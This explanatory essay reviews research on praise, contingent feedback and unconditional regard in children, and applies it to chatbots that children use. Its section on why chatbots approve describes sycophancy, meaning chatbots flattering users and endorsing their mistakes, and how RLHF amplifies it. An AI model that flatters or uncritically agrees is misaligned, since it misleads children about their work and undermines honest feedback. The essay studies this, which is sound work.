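# What research on praise and contingent feedback implies for chatbots children use

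## What praise and contingent feedback are, and which chatbots children use

Praise is a positive evaluation of a person's attributes, performance or product. Parents and teachers use it to encourage children, and developmental psychologists have studied its effects for decades. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), Henderlong and Lepper reviewed the research and argued that praise can strengthen a child's own interest in a task, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and that much depends on whether the child believes the praise is sincere. Children now also get praise from chatbots, which are computer programs that hold a conversation in text or speech, and their responses to what people show them tend to be approving. Few researchers have studied how children interpret that approval, so most conclusions about it start from studies of children with adults, or of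 adults with chatbots.

### One story and three replies

Suppose a seven-year-old writes a story just before dinner. A dragon steals a cake, a knight arrives, and the story stops in the middle of their fight. Her father says, "You're cross that you had to stop." At school, her teacher says, "You spelled 'knight' correctly. Who won?" The girl then types the story into a chatbot and says she thinks it is finished. The chatbot immediately agrees, and tells her that a dragon who loves cake is an amazing idea and that she is a wonderful writer.

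Her father offered emotional validation: he recognised a feeling and passed no judgement on the story. The teacher gave factual feedback, a report on whether something meets a standard that anyone can check, and then asked a question. The chatbot's reply mixes agreement with praise. It agrees with the girl's claim that the story is finished, and it praises, since it evaluates both her idea and her talent favourably. (It could also have praised the process, such as her effort.)

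Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, make much the same distinctions for AI replies. "I understand why you feel that way" validates an emotion without evaluating anyone, while "That is a brilliant insight" is praise. They also note that a chatbot can disagree with someone and still praise too much, or agree without praising at all. The line between factual feedback and praise is less clear. Vennemeyer and colleagues count "That's correct" as praise of the lowest intensity, and sorting real sentences took some judgement. When two of them labelled 1,909 sentences as one of three kinds of praise or as no praise, their agreement was 0.624, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distinction is still worth making with children. "You spelled it correctly" teaches the girl something because the same teacher would have corrected "nite".

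All three replies were contingent, meaning that each came promptly after something the child did and was about it. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, call this back-and-forth "serve and return", a term used by Harvard's Center on the Developing Child, and consider it the main thing that is new about conversational AI for children. Unlike a television character, an AI toy answers what a particular child has said, and it may remember it the next day.

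A contingent evaluation is a judgement that changes with the quality of the work. Identifying one requires comparing a chatbot's replies to better and worse work. Suppose a girl shows a chatbot a hurried story about a dragon and a cake, and it calls the story amazing and her a wonderful author. If it would give the same praise to two careful pages with a proper ending, she has learned nothing about the quality of the hurried story. She would have trouble noticing this, because the reply mentions her dragon and her cake and so looks like a reader's opinion. A chatbot can therefore give contingent replies, which respond to what a child wrote, without giving any contingent evaluations. The question is how this affects a child who takes the replies for judgements.

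How much praise is appropriate also depends on the child. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that loud congratulations suit a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but are excessive for an engineer. Some enthusiasm about a seven-year-old's dragon story is therefore appropriate, but it becomes a problem if the chatbot would have been equally enthusiastic whatever she wrote.

### Why chatbots tend to approve

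Sycophancy usually means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the work warrant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the word more narrowly for affirming a user's stance even where this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, extend it to uncritical support for a user's feelings and evaluations. They note that a chatbot, unlike a human flatterer, has no self-interested motive. They also note that human flattery tends to have an audience, whereas a chatbot's user is usually alone with it, so a child usually has no classmate there to challenge the compliment.

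If the chatbot has no motive, something else must explain the tendency. A large part of the explanation is a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. The developer starts with a model that can already produce many different replies to the same message. People look at pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer.
2. Engineers use these choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. The bigger the gap, the more lopsided the predicted choice.
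3. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In the ideal case the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the score and β stands for how hard the training pushes.

Training can turn raters' mild preference for praise into a strong tendency to flatter, even though nobody asked for flattery and most of the raters' individual choices may have been reasonable. Suppose the starting model has only two replies to the dragon story, one gushing and one candid, and produces each half the time. If raters prefer the gushing reply in 60% of comparisons, the score gap is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The trained chatbot then gushes 60% of the time with β at 1 and 88% of the time with β at 5.

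Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour correlates with high reward among the replies the starting model already gives. Training therefore has little to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses the user's mistake. Even if raters favour agreement in most comparisons, training may not increase it, because a few pairs in which they strongly reject it can outweigh many in which they mildly like it.

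Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreeing replies because they seem kinder or more face-saving, even when the raters do not share the user's belief. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They have not tested this, but it would apply to a child who taps a thumbs-up under praise for her own story, if the developer trains on such taps.

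They did test whether reward models have the bias toward agreement. For each of many factual questions in which a user proposed a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. When they drew several replies from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

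So the push towards agreement is common without being universal, and on most questions the scores favoured correction. The experiment also concerned facts with known answers, and the users were written prompts, neither children nor any other live people. A story has no answer key. A rater comparing two replies to one has less to set against the pleasant reply, and I would expect the lean towards approval to be stronger there,

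 which fits the finding of Vennemeyer and colleagues that chatbots overpraise far more often in moral reasoning than in economics or chemistry. Developers can also push the other way. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from adding sycophancy, a penalty that lowers a reply's score for agreeing with a false belief. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when the agreement is only implied.

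### Assistants, tutors, companions and talking toys

Children use several kinds of chatbot. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sorts chatbots by how companies market them. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are marketed as tools for tasks, information and learning. Companions such as Character.AI and Anima AI are marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance, and their makers often design them to seem caring.

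Tutors are narrower products for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) lists Khanmigo and Gauth AI as examples. A tutor that sets its own exercises can store the right answers, which should make contingent evaluation easier than it is for an assistant responding to a child's story about a dragon. Talking toys put a chatbot inside a stuffed animal or a small robot. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) describes toys that talk back, remember past interactions and simulate emotional responsiveness, and advises parents against them for children aged five and under.

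Marketing is a poor guide to how children use chatbots. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social. Assistant users were more likely to have sought personal advice from an assistant (46%) than companion users were from a companion (28%). Social uses, such as role play and chatting about interests, were more common among companion users (43%) than assistant users (28%). The companion figures rest on only 77 children. A study of companion apps alone would therefore miss much of children's personal conversation with chatbots.

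### How many children use them

Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They found that 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion, and that 16% of all the children used one or the other at least daily. The children came from a commercial online panel, so they are not a random sample of Australian children, though the survey used quotas and weights to match the population.

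EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed a much larger sample of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries. It found that 72% had used generative AI in the past month, counting tools of any kind, including image generators. The figure varied widely by country, with 40% in Ireland, 47% in Spain and 89% in Italy. In the United States, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot. For younger children, the best available figures come from a May 2025 survey of parents, reported in Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*.

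| Survey | Measure | Use by age |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia | Ever used an assistant | 64% at 10–12, 86% at 13–15, 89% at 16–17 |
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia | Ever used a companion | 6% at 10–12, 10% at 13–15, 9% at 16–17 |
| EU Kids Online, 17 countries | Used generative AI in the past month | 45% at 9–10, 62% at 11–12, 78% at 13–14, 86% at 15–16 |
| Common Sense Media, United States | Ever used a chatbot | 58% at 9–12, 71% at 13–15, 77% at 16–17 |
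| Pew Research Center, United States, parents' reports | Child ever uses a chatbot | 3% at 5–7, 7% at 8–10, 15% at 11–12 |

The two American rows are hard to reconcile. Use grew in the ten months between them, and parents do not know about all of their children's use, but in Australia 85% of the parents whose child had used an assistant were aware of it. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap. Either way, it was unusual in 2025 for a seven-year-old to type a story into a chatbot, though 36% of the parents of children aged five to seven told Pew that their child used a voice assistant. Toys may change how this age group uses AI. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), 15% of 1,004 American parents of children up to age eight had already bought an AI toy by December 2025.

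Surveys provide little evidence of how chatbot use affects children, but they include some data on the three outcomes that matter most for praise. One is self-assessment, or how children judge their own ability and work. Among the Australian children who had used assistants or companions, 59% said the tools had at some time made them feel smart or clever, and 62% reassured or proved right, though nobody checked whether these feelings were justified.

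Persistence is whether a child keeps going when the work gets hard. Common Sense Media found that 55% of children who struggle to keep working on something challenging used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. This difference could mean that AI weakens persistence, or only that children who struggle look for help.

The remaining outcome is trust, meaning whom children believe and how much. Only 35% of the American children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. A child who thinks AI can do this has good reason to believe a chatbot when it says her story is finished.

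## Praise for ability, for effort and for results

When the chatbot called the seven-year-old a wonderful writer, it gave her person praise, which is praise for a trait. It could instead have praised the outcome ("That's an exciting fight") or the process, meaning her effort, strategy or persistence ("You found a good way to bring the knight in"). A child who has just done well tends to enjoy all three kinds about equally. Psychologists have found differences mainly after the child later fails at something.

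*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports the best-known experiments, six in all, with 412 American fifth graders aged 9 to 12. Mueller and Dweck's suspicion that praising ability could be harmful went against common opinion. In a poll they had conducted two years earlier, 85% of parents thought they had to praise a child's ability after a good performance to make the child feel smart.

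### Success, praise, failure and another try

The largest experiment had 128 children from three public schools. Each child sat with an experimenter in an empty classroom and went through the same steps.

1. The child had four minutes for ten problems of moderate difficulty from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which one picks the piece that completes a pattern.
2. The experimenter said that the child had done very well and had a really high score. Then 41 children heard "You must be smart at these problems" and 41 heard "You must have worked hard at these problems". The other 46 heard nothing more.
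3. The child chose what sort of problems to do later if there was time. Three of the options offered an easy success or a chance to look smart, which psychologists call performance goals. The other was a learning goal: problems that would teach the child a lot, even at the price of not looking so smart.
4. The child had four minutes for ten much harder problems, and the experimenter said that this time the result was "a lot worse".
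5. The child rated the problems and explained the failure, turning overlapping paper discs to show how much of it came from too little effort, ability or time.
6. The child tried a final set, about as hard as the first.

Mueller and Dweck call the 46 children a control group, but "a really high score" is praise for results. The experiment therefore compares praise for ability, effort and results, and has no group without praise.

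| Mueller and Dweck's largest experiment | Ability praise | Outcome praise only | Effort praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a performance goal | 67% | about half | 8% |
| Wanted to take the problems home (1–6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyed the problems (1–6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Blamed lack of ability (parts of 36) | 16.49 | 13.88 | 9.78 |
| Blamed lack of effort (parts of 36) | 4.94 | 10.58 | 11.96 |
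| Change in problems solved, first set to last | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

The last row is the most surprising. The ability group did worse than at the start, even though the children had more practice by then. It also solved about two fewer problems out of ten than the effort group, although the experimenter had treated the two groups differently in only one sentence.

The experiment measured persistence by children's stated wish to take the problems home, not by how long they kept going. On this measure, most of the difference between effort praise and ability praise came from the harm of telling children they were "smart". Children praised for effort scored only slightly higher than those praised only for their result, and the gap could easily be chance. In another of the experiments, with 88 children, effort praise had a clear advantage over outcome praise (5.20 against 4.28).

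Those 88 children also described the problems in writing for pupils in another state, whom they would never meet, and reported their own scores. In the ability group 38% gave a false score, compared with 13% of the effort group and 14% of the rest, and every false score was in the child's favour. When the children were offered either a folder of new strategies or a folder of other children's average scores, 86% of the ability group and 23% of the effort group chose the scores.

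The experimenter told every child that at least 80% of their answers were right, although the average child had solved 5.2 problems out of ten. The praise therefore did not depend on how well a child had done. This matters a good deal for chatbots, because the experiments show the effect of changing the wording of such praise but cannot show what happens when praise follows the quality of the work.

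### Why one sentence could matter

Mueller and Dweck argue that a child also takes praise after a success as an explanation of why she succeeded. If she hears "You must be smart", she infers that she scored well because she is smart, and so that scores measure smartness. If she later gets a low score, she concludes that she is not smart after all. She can do little about that, so she loses interest. A child who has heard that she worked hard can put the low score down to working less hard, which she can change.

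They also expected ability praise to make intelligence seem fixed. In an experiment with 51 children, those praised for ability agreed more strongly than those praised for effort that people cannot do much to change their intelligence (4.24 against 2.19 on a scale of 1 to 6). A separate group of children gave similar answers after failing, when they no longer had a flattering reason to think of intelligence as permanent.

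Other explanations are possible, and Mueller and Dweck tested several. Children who hear that they are smart might simply expect more and be more disappointed. But when 51 children answered questions straight after their success, the groups did not differ reliably in how well they expected to do next, how much they enjoyed the problems or how much they wanted to continue. Perhaps children believed that the problems were an intelligence test. In another experiment 48 children therefore failed on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, and the effort group still solved more of the puzzles that followed, 6.81 against 4.38. (Their wish to take the puzzles home did not differ reliably on this occasion.)

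Another possible explanation is that children dreaded disappointing the adult who had called them smart. To check this, Mueller and Dweck had a second experimenter, who knew nothing of the earlier success or praise, give the hard problems to 46 children. The ability group again wanted to continue less, at 3.44 against 4.62. This result bears most directly on machines. Praise from a chatbot might be harmless if the harm came from letting someone down, because a chatbot cannot be disappointed. But if the harm comes from how the child explains her own results, the chatbot's lack of feelings does not protect her, provided that she believes the praise. For example, she may hear from a chatbot at home that she is a wonderful writer, then get a poor mark from a teacher who knows nothing of the compliment.

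The children failed the hard problems because these were meant for seventh graders and were too hard for them, but they could not choose that explanation with the paper discs. The effort group's favourite explanation was as mistaken as the ability group's, and was only more useful because it gave them a reason to try again.

### Younger children and smaller changes of wording

In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) studied 64 kindergartners with an average age of five and a half. Each child acted out stories with a doll, and the experimenter spoke for a teacher doll. In four stories the child's doll did a job well, such as finishing a puzzle. The teacher doll then praised the child ("You're a good girl", "You're really good at this" or "I'm very proud of you"), the result ("That's the right way to do it") or the process ("You must have tried really hard",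 or a remark that the child had found a good way to do it and might think of others).

After three successes the children in all of these groups rated themselves and their work almost as highly as the scales allowed. Two stories with mistakes followed, then a final one in which the doll built a Lego house and forgot the windows. The teacher said only, "That house has no windows." On a scale from 0 to 5, the person-praise group gave the house 1.97, the outcome group 3.25 and the process group 3.48. Children who had heard person praise also gave themselves lower ratings for being good, nice and smart than the others did. When the experimenter asked what happened next, some of them said "I'd be punished". Children in the process group were more likely to take the house apart and put in the windows.

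The failures were imaginary, which is kinder to five-year-olds but weakens the evidence, because a child could count as "persisting" just by saying a sentence about windows. One of the process remarks also included a suggestion to look for other methods, which is close to what Kamins and Dweck then counted as a good response. They report the same pattern when they looked at each remark separately, but each group then had only 9 to 12 children.

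Results for outcome praise were mixed. In this experiment, children who received it rated their work and themselves about as highly as those who received process praise. But when the experimenter asked whether a new pupil who got a lot wrong was bad, and whether naughtiness lasts, the outcome group answered much like the person-praise group. Kamins and Dweck had also tested the equivalent kinds of criticism on 67 other children, and outcome criticism helped on different measures. They drew no firm conclusion about outcome feedback.

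In 2007, Cimpian, Arce and colleagues tested an even smaller difference in wording. In an imaginary drawing task, they told some young children that they were good drawers and others that they had done a good job drawing. Neither sentence mentions effort. When a later drawing was criticised, the children praised for a good job came up with ways to correct the mistakes, but the "good drawer" children lost interest and did not, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. "Good drawer" is a generic statement about what sort of person the child is, so one bad drawing counts against it, whereas praise for a single drawing stays true whatever happens to the next. On this evidence, telling a child "You're a wonderful writer" is riskier than saying "This is a wonderful story", even if both are equally enthusiastic.

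Parents, teachers and chatbots all mix these phrases. Zentall and Morris (2010) varied the mixture for five- and six-year-olds and found that the children persisted more when a larger share of the praise was about process, as Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues report in *Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations*. A single "clever girl" is therefore unlikely to matter much when most of the praise in a conversation is about what the child did.

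### Praise at home

Each of these experiments covered a short session. For their 2018 study, Gunderson and colleagues followed 53 children from toddlerhood to learn what years of praise might do (Child & Family Blog, *Praise for toddlers predicts cognitive development in the long term*, 2018). They recorded how parents praised the children at ages one, two and three. They asked the children at seven or eight whether people can change how intelligent they are, and tested their mathematics and reading comprehension at nine or ten.

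Children whose parents had used more process praise were more likely to think that intelligence can grow, and children who thought so did better at school two years later. This held for boys and girls and at all income levels in the sample. However, *Peer Feedback Reflects the Mindset and Academic Motivation of Learners* notes that Gunderson and colleagues found no direct relation between process praise and achievement. Both links in this indirect path can be real while praise makes almost no visible difference to marks, because the combined effect of two weak links is very weak. With 53 children, it is also hard to be sure of either link.

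The larger difficulty is that nobody assigned the parents to a style of praise. In earlier work, Bennett-Pierre and colleagues found that mothers who use more process praise also talk differently about difficulty, focusing more on what makes a task easy or hard than on whether the child finds it so. Such parents probably do many other useful things, any of which could have shaped the children's later beliefs. The children's own traits could also explain the link, since a persistent toddler gives her parents more effort to praise.

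Studies of older children have the same weakness. Pomerantz and Kempner (2013) asked mothers about their praise over ten days, and the 8- to 12-year-olds who had heard more person praise held more fixed views of ability six months later. Boncquet and colleagues (2022) relied on seventh graders' reports of their parents' praise, and a child who already thinks of ability as fixed may well remember person praise better. These results agree with the experiments and make lasting effects more plausible, but they could not establish such effects alone.

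### Attempts to repeat the result

Two decades later, Li and Bates (2019) ran the direct test in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. Their first experiment, with 190 children at a large primary school in Harbin, closely followed Mueller and Dweck's procedure, including the wording of the praise and the paper discs. They dropped the group that heard only about its score so that they could include more children in the comparison between praise for ability and praise for effort.

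After failing, children praised for effort did slightly better than those praised for ability (p = .049, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty). Li and Bates found no such effect on goals, enjoyment, persistence or the explanations children gave for failing. In an earlier draft, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, they reported p = .064 for the same comparison and subtitled the paper "Three failures to replicate". Supporters have since counted the experiment as confirming the 1998 result, as in Progress Focused's blog post *growth mindset debunked not so much* (2020).

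The size of the difference matters more than whether the p-value falls just above or just below .05. Li and Bates put Mueller and Dweck's gap at about 1.3 standard deviations, the equivalent of 20 IQ points, while in their draft the gap in Harbin was about a quarter of a standard deviation. They then ran two more experiments with harder problems, in which praise for intelligence did not harm performance.

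Their later experiments also tried to separate two messages that usually come together, that ability can grow and that effort helps. A third group heard that people cannot change their basic ability but get hard things done by working at them. If this message helps children as much as ordinary effort praise does, the belief that ability grows adds little to the benefit.

Bennett-Pierre and colleagues tested 150 American children aged seven and eight over Zoom, and set out their predictions before collecting the data. The children first solved two easy tangrams, puzzles in which flat shapes make up a picture. After each one, the experimenter said "You finished the puzzle!" In two of the five groups, the experimenter also added either "You must be good at puzzles" or "You must have worked hard on that puzzle". The children then had two minutes to solve a camel tangram that was too hard for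 nearly all of them. Afterwards, the researchers measured persistence with six questions, such as whether the child wanted to work on the camel again.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the process group scored 0.64 for persistence and the person group 0.59. The difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation, is in the direction Mueller and Dweck would predict but well within the range of chance. The process group also thought slightly less of their own puzzle skills and enjoyed the puzzles slightly less than the person group, but chance could explain these differences too. The process group persisted more than children who heard only that they had finished (0.64 against 0.50), but this was one of several exploratory comparisons, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

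The experiment had only 30 children in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large effect and does not rule out a modest one. The children also had a milder experience than those in Mueller and Dweck's study. They failed once, at a game, and nobody told them that they had done badly. Some needed only a few more pieces to complete a camel. But this is closer to how children ordinarily meet difficulty than being told by a stranger that they did a lot worse on a test.

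Earlier results were more mixed than the fame of the 1998 paper suggests. Henderlong Corpus and Lepper (2007), who also used real tangrams, found that among nine- to eleven-year-olds, process praise had an advantage only for girls. They found that any type of praise helped preschoolers.

Mueller and Dweck's findings are unlikely to be due entirely to chance, since in all four of their experiments that included a failure, children praised for ability did worse afterwards than children praised for effort. But small experiments that find a large effect often overstate it. The most reasonable reading is that "You're so smart" can make a later failure harder for some children, but that the effect is much smaller than originally reported and researchers cannot yet say which children or tasks it applies to.

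### The argument over growth mindset

The dispute about praise is often confused with a larger one about growth mindset, Dweck's term for the belief that people can increase their ability through effort and learning. She calls the opposite belief a fixed mindset. Many schools now teach pupils to have a growth mindset. Critics mostly question whether it raises school marks, and by how much.

Estimates of how well mindset predicts achievement have shrunk as samples have grown. Blackwell and colleagues (2007) reported that mindset predicted later mathematics grades with a standardised coefficient of 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Paunesku and colleagues (2015) found 0.06 for overall grades among more than 1,500 students, and Li and Bates found almost no relation among 222 Chinese pupils. Among 221,840 pupils in California, Claro and Loeb (2019) found that the gap in mindset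 went with a difference in yearly progress of 0.07 standard deviations in English and 0.05 in mathematics, about enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. These are also correlations, and doing well may lead pupils to think that ability grows.

In a large trial published in *Nature* in 2019, an online lesson of less than an hour raised the grades of lower-achieving American ninth graders by about a tenth of a grade point. The effect was small, but the lesson is very cheap to deliver. A commenter on Statistical Modeling's *Study finds ‘Growth Mindset’ intervention taking less than an hour raises grades* (2019) looked up the materials and noticed that students were asked why scientists say that working harder makes the brain smarter. The commenter wondered whether the students had simply become more motivated to try. Li and Bates designed their extra group to resolve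 the same ambiguity.

Critics have also questioned Dweck's reporting. Some averages in one of her papers were impossible, just as three children cannot have 1.25 siblings on average. She released the data and explained that she had scored ambiguous answers as halves. According to Slate Star Codex, a blog, this was bad practice, but nobody had shown that it affected the results.

Dweck's main reply, made with Yeager in *What Can Be Learned from Growth Mindset Controversies* (2020), is that researchers should study how the effects of mindset lessons vary, as well as whether the lessons work on average. Yeager and Dweck want standard measures and studies designed to find where the lessons fail and why, for example in classrooms that give pupils little chance to act on what they have learned. This is a fair answer as long as researchers name the favourable conditions in advance. If they look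 for those conditions only after a disappointing result, no result could count against the theory.

The argument over whether mindset lessons raise grades matters less for a child talking to a chatbot, because those lessons explain how learning works and contain no praise. Whether or not the lessons help, "You're so smart" could still do harm, or the wording of praise could make no difference.

### When effort praise goes wrong

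Mueller and Dweck ended their paper by recommending praise for effort and strategy, but they raised some doubts about it. They wondered whether "You must be a hard worker" would turn effort into another trait for a child to live up to. They did not test this, but the phrase has the same form as "good drawer", and a child who is proud of being a hard worker might conclude from one lazy afternoon that she isn't one. They also asked what happens when a child who has often been praised for her effort tries as hard as she can and still fails. She can't explain that failure by a lack of effort.

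Young children usually assume that people who try hard are also clever. Adolescents are more inclined to think that if two pupils get the same mark, the one who worked harder is less able. Amemiya and Wang (2018) argued that effort praise can therefore backfire with teenagers, who take it to mean that the adult does not think much of their ability. The experiments in *You did incredibly well!* show that inflated praise can similarly make a pupil seem harder-working but less smart to children aged 10 to 13. Most children who use chatbots are in or near this age group, so a developer who replaced every "You're so talented" with "You worked so hard" could be giving many of them a worse message.

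The evidence for adults is mixed. Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus (2011) found that college students reported more interest in a task after process praise than after person praise, but they were no more likely to take extra puzzles home.

Effort praise also has to be true. Mueller and Dweck's experimenters had at least watched the child work for four minutes. A chatbot that receives a finished story has no information about how long it took unless the child provides it. If a girl dashes off a dragon story and the chatbot tells her that her hard work really shows, the praise teaches her nothing about writing and shows her that the chatbot will praise effort without evidence of it.

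Naming what the child did avoids most of these problems. In a study by Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, one group of children heard, "It must have been easy to rotate and fit those pieces together." This is hardly praise, and it did not make the children more persistent overall. But when asked what they would do if they got another chance at the camel puzzle, they were more likely to suggest a method than children who heard only that they had finished. The comparison was exploratory, and the groups were not perfectly matched, since these children had been slower on the first puzzle. Still, it makes sense that hearing her method described would help a child think of the next one.

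### When praise helps

Henderlong and Lepper's 2002 review describes when praise is most likely to strengthen a child's own interest in a task, and most later evidence fits it fairly well. The praise should seem sincere and credit causes that the child can control. Mueller and Dweck make this point about effort, though praising strategy is often safer. Praise should also leave the child feeling that she acts for her own reasons, so "Good, you did it exactly as I wanted" is a poor compliment even in a warm tone. It should convey that she is competent without ranking her against other children. Finally, it should imply standards that she can meet again, because extravagant praise for an ordinary story leaves her unsure how to earn it a second time.

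Sincerity is the condition that transfers least easily from adults to machines. In all of these experiments an adult gave the praise, whether in person, through a doll or over Zoom, and Mueller and Dweck checked that the children accepted the explanation that came with it. A chatbot has no private opinion to be sincere or insincere about. What matters is what the child supposes, and a seven-year-old who thinks that the chatbot liked her story may respond as she would to a teacher, while her fourteen-year-old brother may assume that it talks to everyone like that. (Researchers have tried effort praise from robots too, with younger children.)

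Henderlong and Lepper also expected culture to make a difference. Children raised with more emphasis on family and group may care less about acting for their own reasons and be less used to adults who praise them for standing out. Mueller and Dweck found the same effects among white, Black and Hispanic children in a midwestern town and a northeastern city, but all the children attended American public schools. The weak result in Harbin might therefore reflect a Chinese understanding of effort and ability. But the effect might equally look weak because the sample was larger, since Bennett-Pierre and colleagues found no reliable difference between person and process praise in American children either.

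## Accepting the child and overpraising the work

Accepting a child whatever happens, which psychologists call unconditional regard, is different from approving of the child's work whatever its quality. Parents and teachers often defend generous praise by saying that children need unconditional approval, but that phrase covers both. A father who hugs his daughter after she fails a spelling test is accepting her. If he also tells her that her spelling is excellent, he is overpraising her work, which he doesn't need to do to show that he accepts her.

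Conditional regard is affection that depends on success or good behaviour. It differs from honest criticism, though the two are easy to confuse. A teacher who points out that a girl's story has no ending shows conditional regard only if the missing ending makes the teacher less fond of her.

An adult can offer a child unconditional regard and an honest judgement of the work at the same time. The regard would be the same if the child had failed, but the judgement would change if the work had been worse.

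### Three hard cases

| What happened | Accepting the child | Overpraising the work | Making regard conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor story | "I love reading your stories" | "This is a brilliant story" | Taking an interest only in her good stories |
| A lost match | "That was a hard one to lose" | "You played perfectly" | A silent drive home |
| A trivial task | "Thanks, it's nice having you here" | "That's incredible!" | "You're amazing", but only after a success |

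A father who tells his daughter "I love reading your stories" after a poor story usually does no harm. He is saying that he enjoys what she writes, which can be true even if this story stops in the middle of a fight. But if she has just asked him whether the story is good, she will probably hear a yes, even if he didn't quite mean to give one.

An adult can comfort a child after a lost match without giving an opinion on how the child played. Adults go wrong when they think comfort needs a compliment and add one that isn't true. Sometimes a child has played well and lost to a better team, and then it is accurate to say so.

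Telling a child "You're amazing" when she puts a cup in the dishwasher sounds like unconditional acceptance, but it works more like conditional acceptance because it ties being amazing to doing things. The same words would be plain affection at bedtime after a day when nothing went right. "You're amazing" is also person praise, which in Kamins and Dweck's experiment left kindergartners with a lower opinion of themselves after a mistake.

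### The case for unconditional regard

The best-known argument for unconditional regard comes from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy. As Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) summarise it in *Unconditional Regard Buffers Children's Negative Self-Feelings*, children who feel accepted without conditions come to believe that they are valuable as people, so their sense of worth does not rise and fall with their successes and failures. The argument does not require anyone to admire the child's work. If a girl feels secure only because everybody calls her stories brilliant, her sense of worth still depends on her stories.

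Other psychologists have thought that conditional affection is useful. If parents are warmer when a child behaves well and cooler when she does not, the warmth acts as a reward and she should learn to behave well. In 1957 Sears, Maccoby and Levin reported that withdrawing love led children to adopt their parents' values. Assor, Roth and Deci (2004), in *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, agreed that the method could change behaviour but expected it to harm children emotionally. They predicted that children would absorb the rule without accepting the reasons for it, which they call introjection. Such a child studies because she feels she must to be worth anything, and a good mark brings her only brief relief.

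Researchers asked 110 university students how far their parents' affection had depended on doing well at school, doing well at sport, being considerate, and hiding fear or anger. For the last three, students who remembered more conditional affection showed somewhat more of the behaviour (correlations of 0.15 to 0.32). They also felt more inner compulsion to behave that way (0.20 to 0.53).

Conditional affection had no visible benefit for schoolwork. Its correlation with how hard students said they worked was −0.06 for mothers and 0.05 for fathers. Yet students who remembered more conditional affection had less stable self-esteem (0.38 for mothers, 0.25 for fathers) and had felt more resentment towards their parents (0.51 and 0.32). The expected link with shame or guilt after failing at schoolwork was too weak to rule out chance.

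These are adults' memories of childhood, and memory may explain part of the pattern. A student who feels bad about herself may remember her parents as colder than they were. Parents may also find it harder to be steadily affectionate with a difficult or anxious child. Assor and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show causes.

They had partly avoided relying on one person's account in another study, of 124 mothers and their student daughters. Mothers who said their own parents' affection had depended on school success were more likely to have daughters who said the same about their mothers' affection, with correlations of 0.21 for grandmothers and 0.36 for grandfathers. In *The emotional and academic consequences of parental conditional regard*, Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009) later studied 325 Israeli ninth graders, again using reports from more than one person. They distinguished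 between giving extra affection after success and withdrawing affection after failure, and found that withdrawal predicted resentment towards parents.

### Remembering acceptance before a bad report card

An experiment can give better evidence of cause. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues ran one with 247 pupils aged 11 to 15 at a Dutch secondary school. They randomly assigned each pupil a writing exercise that took about 15 minutes.

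- In the unconditional group, 91 pupils wrote about a time when they made a mistake or did something stupid and another young person still accepted and valued them.
- In the conditional group, 80 wrote about a time when someone valued them less for such a mistake.
- In the control group, 76 wrote about making a mistake in front of someone who hardly knew them.

Three weeks later the pupils received their first report card of the year. That evening they rated how ashamed, insecure, powerless, vulnerable and out of control they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the conditional and control groups, pupils with lower grades felt clearly worse. In the unconditional group this link was much weaker and not statistically significant. Among pupils with low grades, those who had written about unconditional acceptance rated their bad feelings 0.27 points lower than the others did (95% confidence interval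 0.06 to 0.48).

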